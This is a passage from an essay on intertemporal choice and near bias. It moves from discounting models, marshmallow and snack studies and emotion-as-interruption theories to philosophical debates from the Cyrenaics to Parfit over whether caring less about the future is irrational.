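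The same paper explains why a reversal isn't proof of hyperbolic discounting. People usually discount small rewards more steeply than large ones. Suppose someone discounts exponentially, but with δ = 0.8 for the 50 units and δ = 0.85 for the 100. On day 0 the rewards are worth 5.4 and 8.7 to her, so she plans to wait. On day 10 they are worth 50 and 44.4, and she takes the smaller one. Strotz's proof doesn't exclude this, because he assumed a person applies the same discount factor to everything due on the same date.

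Economists also use a simpler curve, called quasi-hyperbolic, which discounts exponentially and multiplies every delayed reward by a fixed penalty. With a penalty of one half and δ = 0.98, the person in our example still prefers the larger reward on day 9, by 44.3 to 24.5. On day 10 the smaller reward is no longer delayed, so the penalty doesn't apply to it, and she prefers it by 50 to 45.2. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a paper from 2026, treats the two curves as making the same prediction about reversal. Both predict that she will switch, but in this example the hyperbolic discounter switches days in advance, while the quasi-hyperbolic one switches only when the smaller reward is available immediately.

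### Children and marshmallows

Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments with children aged three to five seem to show plans collapsing. As Obdrzalek recounts, only about a third of the children waited the full fifteen minutes for a second marshmallow. A few ate the first one immediately, but many held out for a while, hiding their heads in their arms or pounding the floor with their feet, before giving in.

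Crossing discount curves don't explain why these children gave in. In our example, the smaller reward gets closer until it becomes too tempting, but in Mischel's experiment the single marshmallow is within reach the whole time and only the second one gets closer. Suppose a child discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05 per minute. At the start, two marshmallows in fifteen minutes are worth 1.14 marshmallows now, so she decides to wait. After ten minutes they are worth 1.6, so waiting should be easier.

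A small child may not know how much of the fifteen minutes is left, and may start to doubt that the scientist is coming back. But people also give up when they know how long they have to wait. In the experiments in *Restricting Temptations* (2013), people who had chosen a larger, later reward knew the length of the delay from the start and could switch to the smaller reward at any time. A substantial number switched, especially when the delay was long. Something other than the remaining delay must have changed while they waited, such as how strongly they craved the smaller reward or how unpleasant they found the waiting.

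The marshmallow experiments are famous mainly because the children who waited longer tended to do better as teenagers. In 2018, Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan tested this in a larger and more varied sample. The link with achievement at fifteen was about half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by two thirds after they controlled for family background, early ability and the home environment. In a 2024 follow-up, the test poorly predicted how people were doing at 26. These studies weaken the claim that waiting for a marshmallow reveals a lasting trait, but they don't explain why a child who has decided to wait gives in.

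### One valuation in the brain or two?

If one brain system favors immediate rewards and another also gives weight to later ones, people might reverse their choices when the first system has more influence. In 2004, Samuel McClure and three colleagues looked for such systems by scanning the brains of fourteen people as they chose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, with delays of up to six weeks.

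Parts of the limbic system, a group of brain areas involved in reward and emotion, were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Areas in the parietal cortex and at the side of the prefrontal cortex, which people use for deliberate reasoning, were active whatever the delay. When people chose the later sum over an immediate one, these reasoning areas were more active than the limbic ones. McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, extended the findings to thirsty people choosing between earlier and later drinks of juice or water, with delays of minutes.

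Kable and Glimcher challenged this interpretation in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007). They estimated how steeply each of ten people discounted delayed money, and the estimates were stable from one session to the next. They used these estimates to calculate what a delayed sum was worth to each person. In the scanner, people chose between a fixed immediate sum and a delayed one that varied. Activity in several of the supposedly impatient areas rose and fell with the delayed sum's value to that person.

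This is hard to reconcile with a limbic system that responds only to immediate rewards. It also suggests another explanation of McClure's results. People usually value an immediate reward more than the same reward later, so a brain area that tracks value will be more active when an immediate reward is available, even if it handles delayed rewards in the same way. To decide between the two views, researchers could compare the brain's responses to an immediate reward and a delayed one that the person values equally. If a separate system for immediate rewards exists, it should still respond more to the immediate one.

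Neither result would settle whether people reverse their preferences. A single system that discounts hyperbolically can produce a reversal, as the table shows. Two systems could also produce one, but they needn't correspond to Plato's reason and appetite. The brain areas McClure linked to reasoning were active in every choice, including when people took the earlier money.

### Could a sensible person appear to reverse?

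Allowing for uncertainty is sensible, but a known, constant risk can't explain a reversal. If there is a one in ten chance each day that an offer will fall through, its expected value falls exactly as it does with δ = 0.9, and the larger reward in our example has the higher expected value on every date.

An unknown risk is different, because it can make someone's preferences appear to reverse when she is only maximising what she can expect to receive. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the person making the offer is completely reliable, and a 60% chance that he is unreliable and has a one in two chance of going back on his word each day. If we ask someone today to choose between 50 units now and 100 in five days, the later reward has only a 42% chance of arriving, so she should take the 50. If we ask her today to choose between 50 units on day 10 and 100 on day 15, both rewards have about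 a 40% chance of arriving, because an unreliable person would almost certainly have let her down by day 10. She should therefore choose the 100.

But she would not break her plan. If the offer still stands on day 9, she has good evidence that the person is reliable, and she should be more willing to wait than before. An experimenter who asks about different delays in one sitting can't distinguish her from a hyperbolic discounter. To tell them apart, he would have to ask her again on day 9.

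Immediate rewards may be tempting partly because they are certain. *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula* describes an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in which 82% of people took a smaller sum when it was immediate, but only 37% did when both sums were delayed. The difference shrank greatly when the researchers made the rewards uncertain. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's confidence in receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, but that this doesn't fully explain why they discount delayed rewards.

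A second explanation applies to choices that people or animals make repeatedly. An animal that takes a small meal quickly can start looking for the next one sooner. Suppose that the choice in our example comes up again one day after each reward. Always taking the smaller reward then yields an average of 50/11, or 4.5 units per day, and always taking the larger one yields 100/16, or 6.3. These are the hyperbolic values for day 0 in the table. If the rewards were only one and six days away, the averages would be 25 and 14.3, and taking the smaller one would be better. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (2025) concludes that such a switch isn't in itself a sign of irrationality.

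This explanation also doesn't predict that people will break their plans. Someone who has waited nine days for the larger reward could take the 50 units on day 10 and start again five days earlier than if she waited. At her usual rate of 6.3 units a day, those five days would be worth about 31 units. Her total would be 81, less than the 100 she would get by waiting, so she should keep waiting.

Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons did not get more food by being impatient. Each trial lasted sixty seconds whichever key they pecked, so the larger reward always gave them more food per minute. They may have followed a rule that works better in the wild. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (2015) discusses the proposal that animals consider only the time until the next reward and ignore any wait after it. This rule does little harm in foraging, where a reward usually leads straight to the next choice,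 but in the laboratory it can make the animal choose the worse option.

The best evidence of a real reversal therefore comes from people who make the same choice twice, once in advance and once when the reward is at hand. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for the following week, then let them choose again a week later. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* reports that people chose healthy snacks more often in advance than on the day. Neither an unreliable promise nor the chance of an earlier next meal explains this well, since both snacks were available at the same time.

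The snack study does not show what changed during the week. People may have been hungrier than they expected, which would be new information, or seeing a chocolate bar may have made them want it more. If people switch because the chocolate is closer in time, they should do so even when it is out of sight and they are no hungrier than they predicted. If they switch because they see it, a bar on the table should tempt them even when they can't eat it until tomorrow.

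## How does an emotion interrupt a plan whose value it does not register?

A discount curve describes a comparison between two goods that a person has in mind. The medical student may not compare anything when the lecturer ridicules her. If she is hasty, in the sense used earlier, she set her plan aside before weighing it, so nothing outweighed it.

A reminder can help show whether this has happened, because it adds nothing new for someone who already had the plan in mind. For example, a friend might catch up with her on the stairs and ask about the two years she has nearly finished.

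### Simon's argument

Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, explained why a mind with limited attention needs a way to drop what it is doing. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser's complaint that information-processing theories of thinking left out emotion and allowed for only one motive at a time.

Simon starts by observing that people can attend to very little at once. He estimates that in a tenth of a second the mind works on only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words. People therefore do anything complicated in steps, each serving a larger goal. To reach an address some way off, for example, someone walks a block, crosses the street, checks the number and repeats this until she arrives.

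A mind like this can still serve several goals by pursuing them one at a time. A person who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish the letter and then eat. She moves on when she has achieved the first goal, done well enough, run out of time or given up. This works as long as her goals together take only a small part of her time and each one arises well before it becomes vital.

Some needs are too urgent to wait until a person finishes what she is doing. A pedestrian in the middle of a conversation, for example, must attend to an oncoming car immediately. Simon concludes that a mind that deals with needs one at a time must therefore have an interrupt. Some process must monitor for urgent needs almost continuously while the person does other things, and it must be able to make her set aside her current activity, which she may resume later or abandon.

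Simon lists three kinds of event that can interrupt people: sudden or intense sights and sounds, bodily needs, and memories or thoughts that arouse anxiety. He suggests that hunger and thirst grow with the hours since the last meal or drink, and that at a certain threshold they become urgent and interrupt whatever the person is doing.

Simon identifies much of what we call emotion with the working of this interruption system. An interruption gives a person new goals and arouses her body, and the arousal produces the feeling. The result is usually useful. For example, a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and carries out an elaborate drill. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place both Simon's theory and their own in a line of theories on which emotions accompany interruptions and conflicts among a person's many goals.

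Simon does not discuss whether the monitoring process can take account of the value of the plan it interrupts, but his premises suggest that it usually can't. The process has to run all the time in a mind that can do little at once, so it must use little of the mind's capacity. It must also be fast enough to respond before it is too late. Working out the value of a four-year course is slow and takes a person's full attention. The process must therefore rely on simpler signs, such as how loud, sudden or unexpected something is, which carry no information about the plan.

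Simon does allow the current goal some influence over how easily it is interrupted. He predicts that electric shocks will interrupt a rat's search for food in a maze less easily if the rat is hungrier. But the strength of a drive is a poor measure of a plan's worth. The student's wish to be a doctor is calm in Hume's sense, so it may protect her plan less well than hunger protects the rat's search.

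### Control precedence

Simon's theory so far doesn't explain why the student is still not thinking about her degree ten minutes after the interruption. The psychologist Nico Frijda offered an explanation. According to Scarantino's *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, Frijda thought of most emotions as tendencies towards a certain kind of action, such as avoiding something in fear or attacking it in anger. Emotions differ from other tendencies, such as scratching your head when you think hard, because they have "control precedence". This means they interrupt other activities, persist when something interrupts them, and take over the person's attention and thinking.

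Scarantino adds that control precedence comes in degrees. Someone facing a charging tiger can think of nothing but escape, while a nervous speaker may want to avoid the audience and still go over her notes. He also argues that people in a strong emotion act short-sightedly because they want to act soon, and so spend less time gathering information, and because they make poorer use of the information they have. A person who wakes to find the house on fire may forget that it is freezing outside and leave without a coat.

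Even a strong emotion leaves some room for other goals. Scarantino uses the term "compatibility control" for checking whether the action a person feels driven to take fits with her other goals. An employee whose boss has insulted her in a meeting may ask herself what getting back at him would do to her career. PsyBlog, a psychology website, summarises two of Frijda's "laws of emotion": emotional responses are closed to goals other than their own, and people naturally consider the consequences of their emotions and adjust them. Both can be true if an emotion makes it harder, but not impossible, to think of other goals. Scarantino holds that people act impulsively when they go very quickly from the emotion to an intention to act now.

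### Hunger, pain and craving

In *Out of Control*, George Loewenstein (1996) grouped emotions with hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain and drug craving as "visceral factors". These feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and change how much a person wants other things. He credits them with much the same useful role as Simon does, and points out how closely parents have to watch children born unable to feel pain. But he thinks a feeling that is useful when moderate can be harmful when intense. Extreme fear, for instance, may make people freeze when they should escape.

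As a visceral factor gets stronger, it narrows what a person cares about in three ways:

- Anything that would not relieve the feeling loses its value. Cocaine addicts report that during a binge food, sleep, money and the people they love stop mattering to them.
- The present counts for more, but Loewenstein thinks this applies only to the thing the person craves. Someone who is hungry is impatient for food, but no more impatient than anyone else for money that she can't spend on food.
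- Other people count for less. Interrogators exploit this when they use hunger or lack of sleep to make prisoners betray their friends.

The second of these claims may be too narrow. *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) mentions that sexually aroused students tended to be more short-sighted in hypothetical choices about money, but gives no figures for this.

Loewenstein mostly describes changes in how people value things, not interruptions of their plans. He quotes the case of a former heroin addict who felt an irresistible craving after a long time without the drug and rushed out to find some. The man knew as he did it that it would be disastrous, so a reminder would not have given him any new information.

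Interruption fits some of Loewenstein's more extreme cases better. He remarks that nobody decides to fall asleep at the wheel. He also describes a woman who had gained more than a hundred pounds since brain surgery. She told an examiner that she wasn't hungry and didn't want a steak, but a few minutes later she saw other patients at lunch, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. She seems to have eaten without first deciding that she wanted to. Because her brain was damaged, the case is weak evidence about ordinary hunger.

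Loewenstein offered his theory as an alternative to hyperbolic discounting. Cookie shops tempt people by venting the smell of baking into malls, although the smell doesn't bring the cookies any closer in time. In the marshmallow experiments, children found it harder to wait when they could see either reward, including the larger one they were waiting for. But a photograph of the rewards helped them wait. Loewenstein suggests that the picture showed them what they would gain without making them hungrier.

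He also relies on a study in which Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most hoped to do without it, but most of them changed their minds once they were in labour and in pain. Christensen-Szalanski explained this by hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein objects that, if so, at least some of the women should have changed their minds as the birth approached, but none did before labour began. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation.

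This objection works against the hyperbolic curve but not the quasi-hyperbolic one, which predicts that people will switch only when they can have the reward immediately. The study also doesn't show that the women were wrong to change their minds, since severe pain is a good reason to want relief.

### How well do people foresee these states?

People who knew how hunger or anger would affect them could allow for it when they made plans. To find out how well people do this, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) varied people's hunger in *Predicting Hunger*, the snack study discussed earlier. Participants chose a snack a week in advance and again on the day. The researchers approached employees in Amsterdam either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and told them at which of these two times the snack would arrive. This gave four groups of fifty people. The healthy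 snacks were fruit, and the unhealthy ones included chocolate bars and crisps. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack. The figures for the day itself are calculated from the number of people who switched.

| State when choosing in advance | State on the day | Unhealthy snack, in advance | Unhealthy snack, on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Just fed | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
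| Hungry | Just fed | 44% | 82% |
| Just fed | Just fed | 26% | 70% |

Everyone in the top two rows was choosing a snack for a time when they would be hungry. Those who had just eaten were less likely than the others to choose an unhealthy one, which suggests that they underestimated how their hunger would affect them. They did take some account of it, since they chose unhealthy snacks about twice as often as people who had also just eaten but were choosing for a time just after a meal.

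The people in the bottom row had just eaten on both occasions, so unexpected hunger can't explain why the proportion choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to 70%. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such people know what they will want, but expect their future selves to show self-control that they are not willing to exercise now. Interruption doesn't explain the switch either, because nothing urgent happens to someone choosing between an apple and a Mars bar at work.

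Even long experience of a craving may not help people foresee it. Ariely and Loewenstein describe a study of heroin users receiving maintenance doses of a substitute drug. Those who had just had their dose valued an extra dose, to be given a week later, about half as much as those still waiting for theirs did.

Ariely and Loewenstein asked 35 male students how they would behave in various sexual situations. The students answered considerably differently when they were aroused, and said they were more willing to take risks. *Love on the Brain* describes a replication with 91 men and women that found a smaller effect. Both studies relied on what people said they would do, so they are weaker evidence about behavior than the snack study, in which people took the snacks they chose.

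### When does a blind interruption pay?

Interrupting a plan without regard to its value can do more harm than it prevents, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose an alarm is right one time in twenty, and missing a threat does 100 units of harm. Stopping whenever the alarm sounds then prevents 5 units of harm on average. If stopping early in a plan does 2 units of harm, it is worthwhile, even though nineteen stops out of twenty are unnecessary. Near the end of the plan, when there is more to lose, stopping does 30 units of harm, so the alarm would have to be right more than 30% of the time to justify it. But an alarm with a fixed threshold stops the plan in both cases.

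One remedy is to think before stopping, but this takes time. Suppose a person can check whether the threat is real, but half the damage from a real threat happens while she checks. The table shows the average loss per alarm under each policy.

| Policy | Early in the plan | Near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at every alarm | 2 | 30 |
| Ignore the alarm | 5 | 5 |
| Check, and stop only if the threat is real | 2.6 | 4 |

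The best response is to stop without thinking if the alarm comes early in the plan, and to check first if it comes near the end. If the threat were so fast that all the damage happened during the check, checking would be no better than ignoring the alarm. Scarantino makes the same point about impulsive action in general, arguing that using only some of the available information can be rational because a person who waited to use all of it could not act quickly.

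This defence applies to much fear and pain, but it assumes that there is a deadline, and people can feel great urgency without one. Loewenstein notes that salespeople insist a car will be gone by tomorrow, presumably because they know a buyer's excitement will fade. The buyer feels rushed but would usually lose nothing by waiting a day.

A person can do much of the work of valuing a plan before the alarm sounds, but the defence also assumes that she can take account of the plan only by valuing it afterwards. A surgeon, for example, can decide before an operation to ignore her phone until she has closed the wound, so she has nothing to work out when it rings. The need for speed explains why people don't calculate a plan's value in an emergency, but not why an earlier judgement of that value should have no effect on how easily they drop the plan.

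Simon thought that experience can change how easily a person is interrupted. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled rider can talk and balance at the same time. A salesman finds customers less stressful once he can predict how they will react. But this learning takes repetition, and few people get to practise coping with an event like a humiliation halfway through a medical degree.

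### The student's resignation

The student's first reaction in the lecture theatre is easy to defend. Simon says that other people are the most active and important part of our surroundings, so we often have to respond to them at once. When the whole year laughs, she may have only a few seconds to answer back or laugh along. The interruption does little harm, since she can borrow a friend's notes if she loses track of the lecture, and even if she walks out, she can come back on Tuesday.

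But she has no such excuse for resigning. The office will still be open next week, so she gains nothing by resigning now, and she could lose two years' work and her career. A quick response was useful while people were laughing, but the emotion that produced it is still affecting her thinking now that she no longer needs to hurry.

The walk to the office would give her time to think, but she may not be able to use it. Whenever she begins to consider the degree, she may remember the laughter, and the memory can interrupt her just as the laughter did. Simon says that a persistent, intense stimulus can keep interrupting even people's responses to it, so that they never deal with the original problem in an organised way. Chrysippus would compare her to his runner, who cannot stop at will.

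How she responds when her friend asks about the two years will help show what has gone wrong. If she stops and turns back, she probably hadn't been thinking of them. If she says she no longer cares about medicine, but cares about it again by Saturday, the shame has temporarily changed what she values, as Loewenstein describes. Or she may agree that she will regret resigning and do it anyway. Interruption can't explain that, because she has now considered the plan and still thinks keeping to it is the better choice.

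## Is it irrational to care less about what is further off?

A student who gives up her university place out of shame may agree a few days later that she gave her degree too little weight. Parfit imagines a man, Proximus, who calmly prefers a worse pain later to a milder one now, and who would not agree that he gives the later pain too little weight. He is mistaken only if later pains and pleasures deserve the same weight as earlier ones. Socrates assumes in the *Protagoras* that they do. The Cyrenaics, who also thought that pleasure was the good, seem to have disagreed.

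### The Cyrenaics on present pleasure

Aristippus of Cyrene, a companion of Socrates, founded the Cyrenaic school, and his grandson Aristippus the Younger worked out its doctrine in the fourth century BC. *The Cyrenaics on Pleasure, Happiness, and Future-Concern* (O'Keefe, 2002) collects the main reports of it. The Cyrenaics said that the goal of action is a particular pleasure, such as the pleasure of this drink now. They held that happiness is the collection of a person's particular pleasures, including past and future ones, and is worth choosing only because of them. Athenaeus reports that neither the memory of past enjoyments nor the expectation of later ones mattered to Aristippus, though Athenaeus wrote more than five hundred years after him.

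The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Cyrenaics* gives four reasons for this focus on the present:

- Pleasure involves a smooth motion in the body or soul and ends when the motion ends. Past and future pleasures involve no such motion, so strictly speaking they do not exist.
- Only pleasures that exist can be good in themselves.
- People can be certain of what they are feeling now but not of anything outside them, so only present feelings are a reliable guide to action.
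- Bad luck may prevent someone from ever collecting enough pleasures to be happy, whereas pleasure here and now is a realistic aim.

A pleasure that does not exist today may still exist next week, and a person can act today to bring it about. O'Reilly distinguishes the claim that we can experience only present pleasure from the claim that we should care only about present pleasure, and she doubts that the Cyrenaics' theory of motions justifies their indifference to pleasures that are not present. As O'Keefe points out, even reaching for a glass of water involves some concern for how things will be in a few seconds. The points about certainty and luck are more persuasive, but they support giving less weight to uncertain pleasures, which a temporally neutral person would also do.

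O'Keefe reconstructs the Cyrenaic position in two ways. On the conservative interpretation, the Cyrenaics valued future pleasures as much as present ones but thought planning for them was self-defeating, because people who toil for future happiness get less pleasure than people who enjoy whatever is at hand. This claim about what works is compatible with temporal neutrality, but O'Keefe finds it implausible, since someone who spends all his money on drinking and gambling in Las Vegas will probably end up hungry and ill.

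On the radical interpretation, what is good for a person at any time depends on what he wants at that time. On this view, as the followers of the later Cyrenaic Anniceris said, his life as a whole has no goal, but each action has its own. O'Keefe's father, for example, worried less about the cancer that smoking might give him in ten years than about the corns on his feet. Socrates would object that the cancer will hurt far more when it comes. A radical Cyrenaic can agree and still say that relief from the corns is the greater good for the father now, because he wants it more.

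O'Keefe cautiously prefers the radical interpretation, mainly because it explains why Anniceris's followers denied that life as a whole has a goal. Terence Irwin suggested instead that the Cyrenaics did not believe in a self that lasts through time. O'Keefe objects that no ancient author attributes this view to them, although hostile writers would have enjoyed reporting it. Sorabji adds in *Exercises Concerned with Time and the Self* that Aristippus thought the motion of pleasure wears out over time, which suggests a self that lasts.

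Aristippus himself may have been less extreme. In Xenophon's account, he agrees with Socrates that adultery is not worth the risk. Aelian, another late author, reports that he advised people to attend to each day because the past has gone and the future is uncertain. Western University's *Philosophy Colloquium 2025-26* (2025) includes a talk that interprets his focus on the present as a kind of therapy. Someone could follow his advice to stay cheerful and still think that next year's pleasures matter as much as today's, so the Cyrenaics are opponents of neutrality only on the radical interpretation.

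### Epicurus on declining a pleasure

Epicurus also held that pleasure is the good, but he thought this was a reason to look ahead. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, preserved in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (trans. R. D. Hicks, 1925), he says that we often pass over pleasures when greater discomfort follows from them, and accept long pains when they lead to greater pleasure. We should judge pleasures and pains by "measuring one against another". Aristippus had said that only the present is ours, but Epicurus says that the future is "neither wholly ours nor wholly not ours", so we should neither count on it nor despair of it.

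The two schools also disagreed about the pleasure of looking forward. Epicurus thought mental pains were worse than bodily ones, because the body suffers only in the present while the mind also suffers over the past and future. He thought mental pleasures were greater for the same reason. The Cyrenaics denied that memory or expectation brings pleasure. They considered bodily pain worse than mental pain, pointing out that people use bodily pain to punish wrongdoers.

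If Epicurus is right about anticipation, looking forward to a pleasure next year can make today more pleasant. Even a radical Cyrenaic could take that into account, because he feels the pleasure of anticipation today. But Epicurus also assumes that next year's pleasure matters now because of how it will feel next year. This seems natural, since anyone who thinks pleasure is good would presumably want more of it. The radical Cyrenaic rejects this assumption because he thinks the only pleasure that is good for him now is the one he wants now, and Epicurus gives him no argument for changing his mind.

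According to *Exercises Concerned with Time and the Self*, Epicurus told people not to postpone joy and thought that a life could be perfect without being long. He also advised them to get used to plain food. Someone content with bread and water seldom has to choose between enjoying himself now and staying healthy.

### Sidgwick and the argument from arbitrariness

Henry Sidgwick held that a mere difference in time is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than another. He thought most people already accepted this, and described an "equal and impartial concern for all parts of one's conscious life" as central to the common idea of pursuing pleasure rationally. Samuel Scheffler replies in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* that Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong about the common idea, because most people have strong preferences that conflict with equal concern.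 But people can think their own preferences unreasonable, and many try hard to resist favoring the near. So Scheffler's observation doesn't settle whether near bias is rational.

Jeremy Bentham listed nearness among the things that make a pleasure more valuable. Sidgwick rejected this because he thought that a pleasure's value depends only on how pleasant it is. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) holds that only the person who has a feeling can judge directly how desirable it is, and only while she has it. When she compares it with feelings she only imagines, she may go wrong because she imagines them imperfectly. In our earlier example, the student can best judge the concert while she is there, and her enjoyment doesn't depend on how far off it was when she booked the dinner.

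Unlike the previous argument, the argument from arbitrariness does not depend on hedonism. If two pains are exactly alike except for their dates, anyone who prefers one to the other needs a reason, and the date doesn't seem to be one. Meghan Sullivan defends a general version in *Time Biases* (2018), arguing that a rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences and that differences in timing are arbitrary. Our attitudes to other people's pain offer some support. Parents would hardly choose the more painful of two dental treatments for their child because it was a year away.

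However, people accept other kinds of partiality. A mother may care more about her own child than about a stranger's without thinking that her child feels more pain. Perhaps someone may care more about the present in the same way. Sidgwick saw that if an egoist may ask why he should sacrifice his own happiness for someone else's, another person may ask why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one later. Parfit developed this into an objection to the theory that reason requires each of us to pursue our own interests. Under that theory, people may be partial to themselves but not to the present, a combination he thought was hard to defend.

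David Brink argues that reason can require neutrality between the times in one life without requiring neutrality between different people's lives, because only the first guarantees compensation. When the medical student gives up a party to pass her exam, she gets the benefit herself, but nobody compensates her if she gives it up to help a stranger. This is a good answer if the student and the doctor she becomes are one person in whatever sense matters for compensation, but Parfit raised doubts about that too.

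### Does near bias defeat itself?

A made-up example shows how near bias can lead someone to suffer more pain overall. Suppose Proximus needs to have a tooth out. Today it would cause him 10 units of pain, and each year of delay adds 2. He discounts future pain exponentially, by a factor of 0.8 a year. In a year's time the extraction would cause 12 units, but he counts this as 9.6, so he waits. A year later he has to choose between 12 units now and 14 in another year. He counts the 14 as 11.2 and waits again. After five years the dentist refuses to wait any longer, and Proximus suffers 20 units of pain instead of 10.

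He never changed his mind. At the start he counted the 20 units of pain in five years' time as only 6.6, so he already preferred to wait that long. His aim was to minimise discounted pain, and by that standard he chose correctly each time. He therefore did not defeat his own purpose, even though he ended up with twice as much pain.

Sullivan argues that a rational person wants her life from now on to go as well as possible. Near bias makes people's lives go worse, so a rational person would not have it. This argument works against anyone who has that aim, as most people probably do. Proximus can reply that he doesn't have that aim, because he cares more about how the next year goes than about the year after.

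Defenders of neutrality also appeal to regret. Proximus can predict that when he is in the dentist's chair, he will wish he had gone five years earlier. But this gives him a reason to go now only if he cares what he will wish in five years, and he discounts that as well. His regret would be stronger evidence of a mistake if he had learnt something new by then, but he will have learnt only how the pain feels.

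### Hume and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Hume would find nothing unreasonable in Proximus. In the *Treatise* (2.3.3), he says that a passion is unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief, either that something exists when it doesn't or that a means will work when it won't. A person can prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater" without making either mistake. On this view, reason can correct someone who overestimates a near pleasure, but not someone who sees that it is smaller than a later one and still wants it more.

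Parfit thought Hume's view was too permissive. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will be real and he will mind it when it comes. He has no false beliefs, so if he is irrational, as Parfit thought, then a preference can be irrational without a false belief, and near bias needs a better defence than Hume's.

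Near bias is less obviously irrational than the attitude of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He ignores a pain that will come just before midnight on Tuesday but dreads the same pain if it will come ten minutes later. Nearness has no such sharp boundary, and nearly everyone responds to it.

*Temporal Neutrality* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2007) explains Parfit's main argument, which compares near bias with our attitude to the past. Suppose you wake up in hospital and can't remember whether you have had your operation. Either you had ten hours of agony yesterday, or you will have one hour of agony later today. Most people would hope that they had already had the ten hours, although this would mean much more pain in their lives. Anyone who condemns near bias because timing cannot matter in itself must condemn this hope too. We also dread future pains that we can't avoid, so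 we can't defend this hope just by saying that the past can't be changed.

Some philosophers accept that it is irrational to prefer pains to be past. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue that anyone who rejects near bias should give up this preference too. Their position is consistent, but people who are sure they are right to feel relieved when a pain is over will find it hard to accept. Such people could take their relief as evidence that timing sometimes matters, but they would still need a separate argument that nearness matters.

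In earlier work on the fear of death, Sorabji called it irrational to have different attitudes to the past and the future. People are horrified that they will not exist after they die, but not that they did not exist before they were born. He discusses Parfit's opposing view in *Exercises Concerned with Time and the Self*. He agrees with Parfit that this is one case of a very common difference in attitude. Anyone would prefer a life of promotions to a life of demotions, for example, even if both contained the same amount of success. They also agree that we cannot call one of these attitudes irrational and excuse the rest.

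Sorabji calls them all irrational because it is not self-evident that a thing's position in the past or future should matter. He thinks natural selection has caused us to react as if it mattered. But he would also be willing to say that natural selection has caused us to treat position in time as a reason, so he is not sure that he and Parfit really disagree about the past and future.

We could explain near bias in a similar way. Animals that ate the food in front of them may have survived better than those that waited for more. This would explain the preference without justifying it. But natural selection presumably also gave us our concern for our own future, so an evolutionary explanation counts no more against near bias than against that concern.

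### Weaker ties to a later self

*The Time Relative Account of Interests* describes the traditional view that a person has reason to care about her own future in a special way because she is the one who will live it. Parfit thought that psychological connectedness and continuity matter, rather than identity. Connectedness consists of direct links such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. Parfit argued that it can be rational to care less about one's distant future because connectedness is weaker over long periods. A woman of seventy, for example, may remember little of being twenty and share few of the aims she had then.

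Such a person discounts the future only for how much she will have changed, so she should care almost fully about a distant year if she will have changed little by then. Over a few weeks the argument makes hardly any difference. The medical student on Thursday evening is very closely connected to the student who will sit the exam, so she can't use the argument to justify going to the party, though she might be able to use it to justify saving little for her old age.

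Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking although he knows that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. If the boy's later self is in some ways like another person, Parfit suggests, his great imprudence may still be morally wrong, even if it is not irrational. Brink objects to the original argument because he holds that the whole continuing person has the reasons to act, not the student at twenty. On his view, weaker connections therefore do not justify caring less.

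Arif Ahmed, in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers weaker ties the best justification for discounting, but finds a problem in the standard version, which treats both connectedness and continuity as reasons for concern. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose half of a woman's concern for her future depends on continuity, which stays the same, and half on connectedness, which halves every ten years. She then gives a benefit ten years away 75% of its full weight, one twenty years away 62.5%, and one thirty years away about 56%.

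Suppose she is now offered 80 units of a good in twenty years or 100 in thirty. She values them at 50 and 56, so she chooses the 100. Twenty years later, the 80 units are available immediately and the 100 are ten years away. She now values them at 80 and 75, so she switches. Someone could exploit her by charging a small fee to exchange the 80 for the 100, and another fee twenty years later to exchange them back. If she cared only about connectedness, and it always weakened at a constant rate, she would discount exponentially and avoid this, but people don't change at a constant rate.

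### Reasons that only resemble near bias

A neutral person also has reasons to prefer some goods sooner, such as the chance of dying before the later good arrives. A woman with a 1% chance of dying each year has about a 90% chance of being alive in ten years (0.99^10), so it makes sense for her to give a pleasure ten years away about 90% of the weight of the same pleasure now. If she gives it only 50%, the chance of death explains about 10 points of the 50-point reduction, and she needs another reason for the remaining 40 or so.

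Her tastes may also change. A twenty-year-old who turns down a free ticket to a music festival in fifteen years may expect to have lost interest by then. People may also want money sooner because they can use it to pay off a debt or invest it. To find out whether someone has a pure preference for the near, we would have to ask whether she would still want the sooner good if she were certain to get whichever she chose, certain to enjoy both equally, and unable to gain anything else by having it early.

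Few everyday choices meet these conditions, so an onlooker can easily mistake a sensible allowance for near bias. People can also make the opposite mistake about themselves. A smoker may say that he might be run over tomorrow, but this risk is far too small to justify the weight he gives to his next cigarette.

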